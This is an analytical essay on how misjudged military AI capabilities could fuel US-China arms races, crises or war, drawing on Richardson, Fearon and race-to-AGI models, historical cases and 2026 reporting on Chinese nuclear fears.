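The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race is still the best known. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as a pair of equations, one for each state. The equation for state A is:

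dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the amount of arms A has, y is the amount B has, and dx/dt is how fast A's arms are growing. The coefficient k is how much B's arms speed up A's building, and a is how much A's existing arms slow it down, because arms are expensive. The constant g stands for grievances and anything else that makes A build regardless of what B has.

Now suppose that two identical states each overestimate the other's arms by a proportion e. Each responds to (1 + e) times what the rival really has, so k becomes k(1 + e). The two states stop building when growth is zero, which happens when each has

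g / (a − k(1 + e)).

If g is 10, a is 1 and k is 0.6, two states that perceive each other accurately each end up with 10/0.4, or 25, units of arms. If both overestimate the other's arms by 30%, each ends up with 10/0.22, or about 45. The increase is about 80% because each state responds to arms that the other built only in response to it. If both overestimate by 70%, k(1 + e) is 1.02, which is larger than a, and both keep building without limit. This happens once the overestimate reaches two-thirds.

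The argument in five premises needs only one state to be wrong, and the effect is then smaller:

| Overestimate | Both states make it | Only A makes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 each | 25 each |
| 30% | 45 each | A has 33, B has 30 |
| 70% | No equilibrium | A has 52, B has 41 |

In the last column, B judges A's arsenal accurately and still ends up with more arms, because A really has built more. B's analysts could truthfully report that A was arming, and A's analysts could then cite B's build-up as proof that they had been right.

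These results depend heavily on the form of the error. If each state overestimates the other by a fixed 10 units instead of by a percentage, the race always stops, with each state at 40 units. A runaway race occurs only if the error keeps growing with the rival's forces and intelligence agencies never notice it.

The results also depend on what the states respond to. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, describes a version in which each state responds to the difference between the rival's arms and its own. With the same numbers, this version would imply 10 units each with accurate perception, about 12 with a 30% overestimate and about 17 with a 70% overestimate. Richardson thought this version inadequate because it never produces a runaway race when perception is accurate, and he believed such races occur.

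In the equations, neither state plans ahead, learns from its mistakes, negotiates or runs out of money. Richardson said they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations also treat arms as a single quantity, which makes some sense for battleships but very little for software that costs nothing to copy.

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Before adjusting for inflation, they grew about 10% a year, and 21% in the last year. He found a "marvelously good fit" between his model and these figures, but he fitted a line to only four points.

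The wider evidence that states arm in response to each other is weak. Smith finds little sign of stable Richardson equations in data on military spending. India's and Pakistan's spending seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both became nuclear powers. Even a good fit would not show that two states were responding to each other. Their spending could grow at the same rate because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both fear a third country. The equations can show that a small, persistent error could have a large effect, but not that this has happened.

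### A race to be first

Richardson's states compete over quantity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a model of two states competing to be first with a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system. It works as follows:

1. Each state has a research capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
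2. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work takes effort away from the race, so a state's performance is its capability minus its safety.
3. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the decisiveness of the race, m. A state that is ahead in performance by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)).
4. The winner uses the technology. If its safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that this goes well and a 30% chance of a disaster that harms both states equally.
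5. A successful winner gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives both states 0. If the rival wins and succeeds, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0.9, seeing the rival succeed is worth only 0.1, which is hardly better than a disaster.

When m is low, luck matters a lot. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, about 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues think m is low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear.

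In one model of an arms race, how careful states are depends on what they know about their own and each other's capability. If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety, and they are fairly careful because neither knows whether cutting corners would help. If each knows its own capability but not its rival's, strong states are careful and weak ones take risks, because a weak state can probably win only by cutting corners. If both capabilities are public, the states' caution depends on the gap between them.

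In the limit where m is infinite, the better performer always wins, and the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/η, where Δ is its lead in capability and η is the enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.11 and an 89% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.9 gives a safety level of 1 and no chance of disaster.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the laggard gains nothing by overtaking it. With a lead of 0.1, that level is 0.11. To overtake the leader, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.011, so its expected payoff from winning would be about 0.011. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.1 with a probability of 0.11, so its expected payoff is also about 0.011. If the leader had been any more careful, the laggard would have cut its safety and won. With a lead of 0.9, the leader can be completely safe and the laggard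 still gains nothing by overtaking it.

Public information therefore makes rivals more careful when they are far apart in capability, but it can make close rivals reckless. Which effect is stronger depends on m. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public capabilities were safer than private ones when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a rival little, so two rivals who know they are close can still be careful.

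In an extended version, the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance because both states run tests during the race. The more the loser's safety matters, the less safety both states choose, because each bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version is closer to military AI, since both sides will field it and either could cause an accident.

### What the race model says about overestimates

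This model is about information asymmetry. The states may be uncertain about each other, but their beliefs are right on average, so an overestimate of the rival has to be added. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.9 but thinks it is only 0.1. In the fully decisive case, it will choose a safety level of 0.11 instead of 1, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 89%. This gives some formal support to the fear that overestimating China could lead American laboratories or forces to skip tests.

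In this model, a leader's overestimate of its rival endangers everybody, but an underestimate mainly harms the leader itself. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and the leader thinks it is 0.9. The leader will be completely safe, and a laggard that knows about the mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.9. The leader then loses the race, but the chance of disaster is only about 10%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model doesn't show that overestimating a rival makes a state build more, because each state's capability is fixed from the start and the state chooses only how careful to be. They illustrate the model with four historical cases, including the missile gap, but their evidence for that case is that the Americans built many missiles, not that they built them unsafely.

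Accurate information started a race in the case of Sputnik. While President Eisenhower underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, he did not hurry the American one. After the launch he gave the American programme priority, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. If those rivals had known about the weapons, they might have started a race.

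### An earlier model and a later one

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has nearly the same payoffs and allows any number of teams, but the team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everybody knows both |
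|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Complete ignorance is always safest, but it isn't a realistic policy because a state can hardly avoid knowing what its own laboratories can do. Of the two realistic cases, secrecy is more dangerous in the first row and openness in the last. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other, but their results show that this isn't always true, as they acknowledge later in the paper.

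In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is a bitter enemy and fairly close behind will gamble on an unsafe technology, but the shared risk falls if it catches up. Closing the gap can therefore make a desperate state more careful, whereas in another model a narrow gap makes both sides reckless. To use these models to decide what to tell a rival, a government would first need to know how decisive the race was, how much the two states hated each other and how far apart they were, which it relies on intelligence to estimate.

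### The German atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project is the best-known case of a state building a weapon out of fear of a rival that was not close to having one. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in late 1938, and physicists who had fled Germany knew how good their former colleagues were. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. After the war he said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1947 issue of Newsweek for this quotation but say he wrote it to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.

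The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, though it was closer to a planning assumption than to a confident estimate. People could believe that a German bomb would be a catastrophe without believing that it was likely. The fear also wasn't the only reason for the Allied bomb project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American and British governments had become much more confident that they could build one, and spending rose until the project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

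Germany did not respond, because it knew very little about what the Americans were doing. The United States was racing against an opponent that had hardly entered the race, so no spiral developed between them.

In late 1944 American investigators in Europe found papers showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was very improbable, but some worry remained until they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the factories had been built, the war with Japan continued, and American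 officials were thinking about the Soviet Union.

The case is good evidence that an overestimate can help start a programme and that correcting it late may not stop the programme. The nuclear arms race that followed was between the United States and the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders knew about the American bomb from their spies and were responding to a weapon that worked.

### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

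China's reaction to American AI in 2016 is a more relevant case. The Pentagon was openly promoting its Third Offset Strategy. In March, three days after AlphaGo's match against the Go champion ended, Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College published an article on how AI would change the rules of war. Scharre cites it as an example of Chinese writing about battles too fast for people to control. The timing suggests that AlphaGo prompted the article, though Chen might already have been working on it. Zeng's study of Chinese journals found that expert interest in the subject grew rapidly in these years. Beijing published its national AI plan in July 2017.

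In May 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions and the machines made them faster, "even if they're bad". He was describing what a future rival might do, but a Chinese reader could easily have taken his remark as a sign of what the United States was preparing to build.

There is decent evidence that each side noticed the other and responded. In 2018 the Pentagon official Michael Griffin called for more investment in AI, saying that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper of the US Air Force was warning of a "digital arms race with China".

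The evidence that China was responding to an overestimate is much weaker. Some Chinese authors misread American plans, but the Third Offset was a real effort to keep the US military ahead of countries such as China. A Chinese leader who understood it perfectly would still have had a reason to invest in military AI. AlphaGo was also real, although it was a civilian program.

China's plan was not mainly a military document either. The Obsolete newsletter article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the plan introduces its goal of leading the world by 2030 in terms of innovation and economic growth. The target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which the article describes as normal industrial ambition. China might have published a similar plan without the Third Offset, since AI was clearly going to be valuable.

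### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Obsolete went through the almost 800-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending an American race. None was evidence that China was racing. The report also made basic errors, such as referring to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calling OpenAI a model when it is a company. It defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the commission's most important recommendation, though they don't prove that the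 commission was wrong about China.

In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the writer Gwern summarised what the physicist Steve Hsu heard on a visit to Beijing and Shanghai. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, yet he found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in an AI race. According to this account, the Chinese were quietly confident that they could catch up a few years after anyone else's breakthrough. One visitor's conversations can't rule out a secret project, but Hsu's report is somewhat credible because it went against his usual view.

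Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. He acknowledged risks but would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver worried more about complacency. The interview appeared about a week after DeepSeek's R1 shook investors, which made Kuiken's warning look sensible.

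Kuiken's argument is better than Helberg's claim because it is a planning assumption and doesn't require China to be racing. American intelligence did forecast the first Soviet bomb years too late. But a planning assumption is reasonable only if someone has weighed the risks of acting on it, and an American Manhattan Project might start the Chinese one. R1 wasn't evidence of a government programme to build AGI, and Kuiken's reasoning is very hard to test because he would expect to see no evidence of a Chinese project before a surprise.

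Katzke and Futerman argue against the proposal using its own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that saw a rival about to get it would have good reason to attack first. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be terrible. They conclude that both countries should prefer that neither builds superintelligence, and that each would race only if it expected the other to.

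One illustration, as interpreted here, gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one-ninth. With these payoffs, the United States should race only if it is at least 89% sure that China will, and an unsupported claim that China is already racing could push its estimate past that threshold. However, the payoffs are invented, and a government that put a higher value on winning alone would need much less certainty to race.

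The commission's proposal is the clearest example here of officials using a weakly supported claim about a rival to argue for a race, but it is not yet an example of such a claim causing one. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not significantly influenced American military or industrial policy, and there is no good evidence that China changed its plans in response.

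### Other reasons to build

A company may train a larger model to win customers, whatever either government believes. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that profit drives AI development and that revenue and market share are the best measures of success. Armed forces get better models as a by-product. Even if the United States and China had perfect information about each other's armies, American AI companies would still compete with Chinese ones and with one another.

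Domestic politics can have the same effect. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden AI developers with rules, according to Lawfare. A senator who opposes regulation for other reasons would find this argument convenient. The Biden administration used the same rivalry to justify export controls. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior team "came back to China". Politicians have used the race to support very different policies, which suggests that some chose the policy first.

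Programmes can also cut corners without pressure from a rival. The US military's V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development and killed 30 people. Its developers had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. If an army fields a badly tested AI system, the real reason may likewise be a budget deadline, even if officials cite fear of China.

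Some scholars doubt that states respond much to each other. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction account of arms races "highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that national arms policies mostly followed their own internal logic. That goes too far for the United States and China, whose officials constantly name each other, but it is a useful warning against treating every purchase as a response to the rival's last one.

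The most serious alternative to misperception as a cause of arms races is real hostility. The United States and China disagree about Taiwan, and each is preparing for a possible war with the other. If Chinese planners correctly believe that the US Navy would use AI to find their submarines, they have a reason to build better ones. An accurate estimate of how well the software works would change only how many they need. Glaser argues that arming is sometimes rational even if the rival will arm in response.

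Hostility and misperception can overlap, though, because a state can misjudge its rival's motives. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on a rival's aggressive intentions is defensiveness. In his equations, that would mean mistaking a large k (the rival's reaction to the state's own weapons) for a large g (the rival's grievances). A state can make this mistake even if it counts its rival's weapons correctly, so a better count would not correct it.

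Historians can sometimes tell these causes apart by looking at what a government did after it learned that its estimate was too high. In September 1961 American intelligence sharply cut its estimate of Soviet missiles, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of its own. The build-up should have slowed much sooner if the overestimate had been its only cause. For military AI, the equivalent evidence would be a budget that rose after an alarming estimate and then fell or stopped rising once analysts withdrew the estimate, but no such case is publicly known.

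## How misjudged capabilities can lead to crisis or war

States can race for years without coming close to war. For example, nobody expected the race over Japan's Fifth Generation computers to end in a war. In a crisis, leaders believe that war may be close and have little time to decide what to do. Crises and wars can also start without a race. Britain, for example, was planning to shrink its navy when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

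Nobody has traced a war to a misjudged AI capability. Arguments that such a war could happen draw on theory, experience with other weapons and a few recent scares.

### Dividing a prize worth 100

Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war starts from the puzzle of why states fight when war harms both sides. Both should prefer to agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce and avoid the losses.

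Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 5 in a war, whoever wins. If both think A has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 50 − 5 = 45 from fighting. Any division that gives A between 45 and 55 is then at least as good for both as war. Now suppose A thinks its chance is 70%, perhaps because it trusts a new AI system for finding ships, while B still thinks A's chance is 50%. A won't accept less than 65 and B won't concede more than 55, so no division satisfies both.

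| A's chance of winning, according to A | According to B | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45 | 55 |
| 70% | 50% | 65 | 55 |
| 40% | 60% | 35 | 65 |
| 30% | 50% | 25 | 55 |

In the third row, each state overestimates the other and gives itself only a 40% chance of winning. The range of acceptable divisions grows to 35–65. In this model, underestimating a rival therefore raises the risk of war, while overestimating it can restrain a state. In the last row, only A overestimates its rival. This also makes war less likely, but B may persuade A to accept 25 when A could have insisted on 45.

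With these costs, a deal exists unless A rates its own chance of winning more than 10 percentage points higher than B does. A mistake about one AI system can prevent a deal by itself only if it moves the estimate for the whole war by that much. An admiral who overrates the navy's ship-recognition software may raise the estimate by two or three points, which would not be enough.

War can also start when nobody has a false belief. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won. A would win a war 70% of the time if its military AI works well and 50% of the time if it doesn't. A knows whether its AI works, but B knows only that there is a 30% chance that it does. If B offers 65, A will always accept, and B will keep 35. If B offers 45, A will accept only if its AI doesn't work. The lower offer gives B a 70% chance of keeping 55 and a 30% chance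 of a war worth 25 to it, which averages 46. Since this is more than 35, B will make the lower offer and run a 30% risk of war. A can't prevent this by announcing that its AI works, because it would gain from saying so even if it didn't. If B overestimated A and put the chance of working AI above two-thirds, it would offer 65 and there would be no war.

AI may make such disagreements more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may both expect to win. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its networks. Their article is mostly about AI far more intelligent than people, but both arguments also apply to much weaker systems.

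The model leaves out a great deal, including factions within governments, prizes that are hard to divide, and the fact that leaders seldom think in percentages. Its result also depends on the cost of war. If that cost were above 50 for each state, an acceptable division would exist even if both were certain of victory. Overconfidence alone is therefore a less convincing explanation for all-out war between two nuclear-armed countries, though it could still lead them into a limited one.

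### Attacking before the rival gets stronger

A state that overestimates how strong a rival will become may start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. To do so, it must believe that the balance of power is shifting towards the rival, that the rival will use its new strength to take something valuable, and that any promise by the rival not to do so would be unreliable. It must also believe that an attack would stop the shift.

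Suppose states A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would settle who gets both, and A would lose 5 by fighting. A has a 70% chance of winning now, so it expects 0.7 × 200 − 5 = 135 from attacking. If it waits, B can give it at most 100 this year, and next year A can count only on what it could get by fighting then. If A expects its chance of winning to fall to 50%, that is 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, so peace can be worth up to 145 to A. But if A expects its chance to fall to 30%, it can count on only 25 next year. Peace is then worth at most 125, so A attacks. An exaggerated forecast of B's AI could lower A's estimate from 50% to 30% and so lead to war. B could promise A a larger share next year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

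Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could create such expectations very quickly, because AI that helps to build better AI might give one country a decisive lead. The main objection is that the lead may be smaller or shorter than the attacker fears. They cite Fearon's own view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI, and other scholars who think spies would soon steal any advantage. A preventive attack might also fail to stop the rival. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model elsewhere, and the surviving engineers would still know how to train another one.

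The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that overestimates can contribute to a preventive attack. In October 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. American leaders had overestimated Iraq's weapons but were rightly confident that they could defeat its army. Fear of a rival's future strength is most dangerous when a state believes it can still win a war. The estimate wasn't the only reason for the invasion, since some officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years.

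### Attacking because the rival seems about to

In a pre-emptive war, a state strikes because it thinks its rival is about to attack. It must also think that whoever strikes first will do much better, since otherwise it could wait and see.

In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, suppose both states know that A would win 60% of the time if it struck first and 40% of the time if B did. A won't accept less than 55. B could strike first too, so it also wants at least 55, which leaves at most 45 for A. No division satisfies both, even though neither state misjudges anything. If the chances were 53% and 47% instead, any share for A from 48 to 52 would satisfy both.

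Two states could therefore move closer to war by making the same mistake about AI. Suppose the attacker's true chance of winning is 53% and the defender's is 47%, but both states believe the odds are 60% and 40% because they think AI would let an attacker blind the other side's satellites and paralyse its headquarters within minutes. They agree on the odds whichever state attacks first, but they no longer have a deal that both prefer to attacking. Their error is about the technology rather than the rival, so a perfect count of the rival's drones wouldn't correct it.

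The main objection is that pre-emptive wars are very rare. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) identifies only three among all the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Leaders who fear an attack usually have reasons to wait, since they may be wrong, the rival may back down, and other countries will blame whoever fires first. Still, these three wars show that leaders sometimes attack despite such reasons, and the First World War was among the worst in history.

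### Launching for fear of losing the missiles

A nuclear state might also launch early because it believes an attack has already begun and will destroy its missiles on the ground. Its leaders would do this only if they thought most of their forces were vulnerable, trusted the warning, and saw no time to confirm it.

Suppose that launching in response to a false alarm would do 100 units of harm, because it would start a nuclear war. If the alarm is real and most of the state's missiles would survive, failing to launch does only 5 units of harm, since the state can retaliate later. Launching then makes sense only if the chance that the alarm is real is above 100/105, or about 95%. If the leader thinks that nearly all the missiles would be lost, failing to launch might do 25 units of harm, and the threshold drops to 100/125, or 80%. A leader who overestimates the rival's ability to find missiles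 will therefore launch on weaker evidence, which could be the most dangerous effect of overestimation.

The main objection is that a country can deter an attack even if most of its weapons wouldn't survive one. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). If an attack destroyed 95% of them, 31 would remain, and few American presidents would accept the loss of 31 cities for anything they could win. Missile defences might stop some of the remaining warheads, but an attacker could hardly count on stopping them all. Launching early also wouldn't save the country under attack. But Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the fears were unjustified.

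Cyber attacks could make the choice harder. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had ordered an attack, according to US and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If they were wrong about the rival's AI, they could misjudge whether the attack was real or who was responsible.

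### The claim about 90 seconds

The best recent evidence of such fears is a New York Times article of 23 November 2026, for which Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. The studies warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could reach a nuclear decision in "90 seconds or less", compared with the 15 to 30 minutes it has usually needed.

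This is a forecast, because the researchers wrote that the United States "could" do it. The fuller version of their sentence in Noude (2026), *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, refers to AI "and other technologies". Noude mentions no test, calculation or American document behind the figure. He adds that the review reported fears and forecasts, did not show that AI could already find China's missiles, and quoted no official statement from Beijing.

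Even the starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes fits only some situations. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that leaders may have only minutes to decide if they want to launch before incoming missiles land, but could have days or weeks in other cases. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* says that the president would have tens of minutes at best and perhaps much less. The figure is therefore plausible for an American president responding to an attack. But the Chinese researchers mainly fear an American first strike, and a president planning one could take as long as he liked.

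The whole process also seems unlikely to take only 90 seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that American nuclear operations still depend on spoken orders from the president, which human officers pass down the chain of command. AI might sort sensor data and draw up options within seconds, but the president would still have to listen, think and speak. A faster American decision wouldn't shorten the missiles' flight. A long-range missile takes up to half an hour to arrive, so China's leaders would keep most of their warning time if their sensors worked, though they would have less if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

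AI could also hurt China by shortening the time between an American satellite spotting a mobile launcher and a weapon hitting it. There is some evidence for this from conventional war: *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) describes AI shortening the decision cycle in the American and Israeli attack. But Iran's forces were much easier to strike than China's, and commanders can take risks with conventional bombs that they wouldn't take with nuclear weapons. The Iranian case is evidence about the speed of targeting, but it provides very little evidence about whether the United States could find almost every Chinese launcher at once.

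A week after the review appeared, Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) gave a longer version in Arabic. Its headline said that Beijing itself was sounding the alarm. The article first presented the 90 seconds as something Chinese researchers feared, but its last paragraph described the compression of nuclear decisions to 90 seconds as though it had already happened. It also applied the figure to decisions in nuclear crises generally, whereas the researchers had written about American decisions. An official who read only this version could easily be misled about both countries.

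Press reviews of Chinese military writing have caused disputes before. An earlier New York Times article suggested a possible major shift in China's nuclear doctrine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* examined the article's sources and found little evidence of such a shift in the Chinese texts. This is a good reason to read the originals before treating the hundred studies in the newspaper's 2026 review as a single Chinese view. It doesn't discredit the 2026 review, because the criticism concerned other documents and came from an organisation that campaigns for arms control.

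### Chinese experts disagree

Many Chinese experts worry about AI and nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Chinese experts are concerned that AI could weaken deterrence and intensify escalation. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* summarises Chinese views that American AI could expose launch sites on land and at sea, and that neither country could reliably predict what the other's AI would recommend in a crisis.

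Other Chinese experts doubt the threat. In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter contrasts a 2021 commentary in the PLA Daily with a 2020 article in a Chinese journal. According to the commentary, drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy China's ability to retaliate. According to the journal article, drones with conventional explosives are poor weapons against hardened silos and can't easily hunt for launchers in mountain caves or submarines in a vast ocean. Both were forecasts, and drones have improved greatly since then. But better software doesn't enlarge a small drone's explosive charge, so the objection about silos still looks strong. The objection about submarines depends more on sensors and the number of drones, which could change.

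The same experts disagree about whether AI would give leaders more or less time. Some hope that it will sort warning data quickly and tell false alarms from real ones, which would give leaders longer to think. Others fear that it will make mistakes because it has so few examples of nuclear crises to learn from, or because an enemy has fed it false data. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) were less worried about AI output that people have time to check than about output meant for rapid decisions, when nobody can check it.

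All these authors lack information about what the other side has built. In *Nukes and AI*, from the podcast ChinaTalk, an expert said the details of how each country is integrating AI into its military are "obviously a well-kept secret". The review therefore can't show whether the Chinese researchers are overestimating the Americans or have guessed correctly about a secret programme.

### Are the silos a response to AI?

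China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. The evidence that fear of American AI caused these actions is weak.

Commercial satellite images revealed China's large silo fields in 2021, so Beijing must have decided to build them before most of the recent AI studies appeared. AI could still have been a factor, because Chinese scholars were already worrying about it in 2019. But Beijing had older and more obvious reasons. Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank, points to American missile defences and tactical nuclear weapons, both of which Beijing saw as provocative. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found experts divided over whether China was responding to new military threats at all.

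The two kinds of basing also address different fears. A government that worries about an enemy finding its missiles would put them on submarines or trucks and keep moving them. Silos can't move and are visible in satellite pictures, but they force an attacker to use many warheads. Xiaodon Liang (2026) of the Arms Control Association reports that, according to American intelligence, China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. If the United States didn't know which silos were loaded, aiming two warheads at each of the 320 would take 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 it has deployed. Better AI might help it guess which silos were empty, but China had a reason to build the silos that didn't depend on AI.

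Silos may also matter because China could protect the missiles in them by firing early, which is what the theory warns about. The Pentagon thinks China is building sensors that would let it launch on warning, before the first enemy warhead explodes. Beijing says it will never use nuclear weapons first and keeps its forces at the "minimum level" needed, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists considers it too early to tell how the expansion will affect Chinese nuclear policy.

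Noude reports that fear of American AI could have a more modest effect, making China less willing to limit its arsenal. That would be a serious harm even if no crisis followed. The link to AI would be hard to prove, because China had already refused such limits for years, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an American intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), officials called off the operation after discovering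 that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that they found the error shortly before the planned operation.

The false report concerned cargo rather than China's military AI, but it shows how an unchecked report can start military action. One analyst's mistake became an official report that went to other parts of the military, and forces made plans around it before anyone caught the error. A false report that a Chinese AI system was about to disable American satellites could spread the same way, and it would be harder to check because sailors can't inspect a Chinese command network the way they can a container.

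CNN's account depends on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". Other officials could confirm that the report was false, but the claim that it almost started a war is a guess about how China would have reacted. An earlier incident gives a reason to doubt that guess. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, an inspection in a Saudi port found none, and China was furious but did not fight. Boarding a ship by force in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, but the result would probably still have been well short of a war between the two countries.

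The false intelligence about the Yinhe did not come from a chatbot. AI may make such errors more common because it lets one analyst produce a convincing report quickly, but the outcome in both cases depended on whether somebody checked the intelligence before the ships met.

### Software that reads the news

Armed forces may also leave some of their judgments about rivals to software. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for tools that would gather news, social media posts and business data and use them to predict political tension and unrest. One request was for "trend prediction for certain types of events", and another was for a tool to help commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad. The researchers worry that if Beijing came to rely on such tools, American signals meant to deter or reassure it might not have the intended effect. They don't know whether the PLA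 adopted any of the tools.

A diplomat who wants to calm a crisis usually chooses words for particular readers. Software might weigh those words against thousands of angry posts and newspaper columns. Suppose the US Navy pulls a carrier back from the Chinese coast to show restraint. A Chinese officer who knows the American admiral may understand this, but a model trained on past wars might classify the move as a withdrawal from missile range before an attack. The model could also count one alarming story many times because many websites copied it, or treat planted false stories as true.

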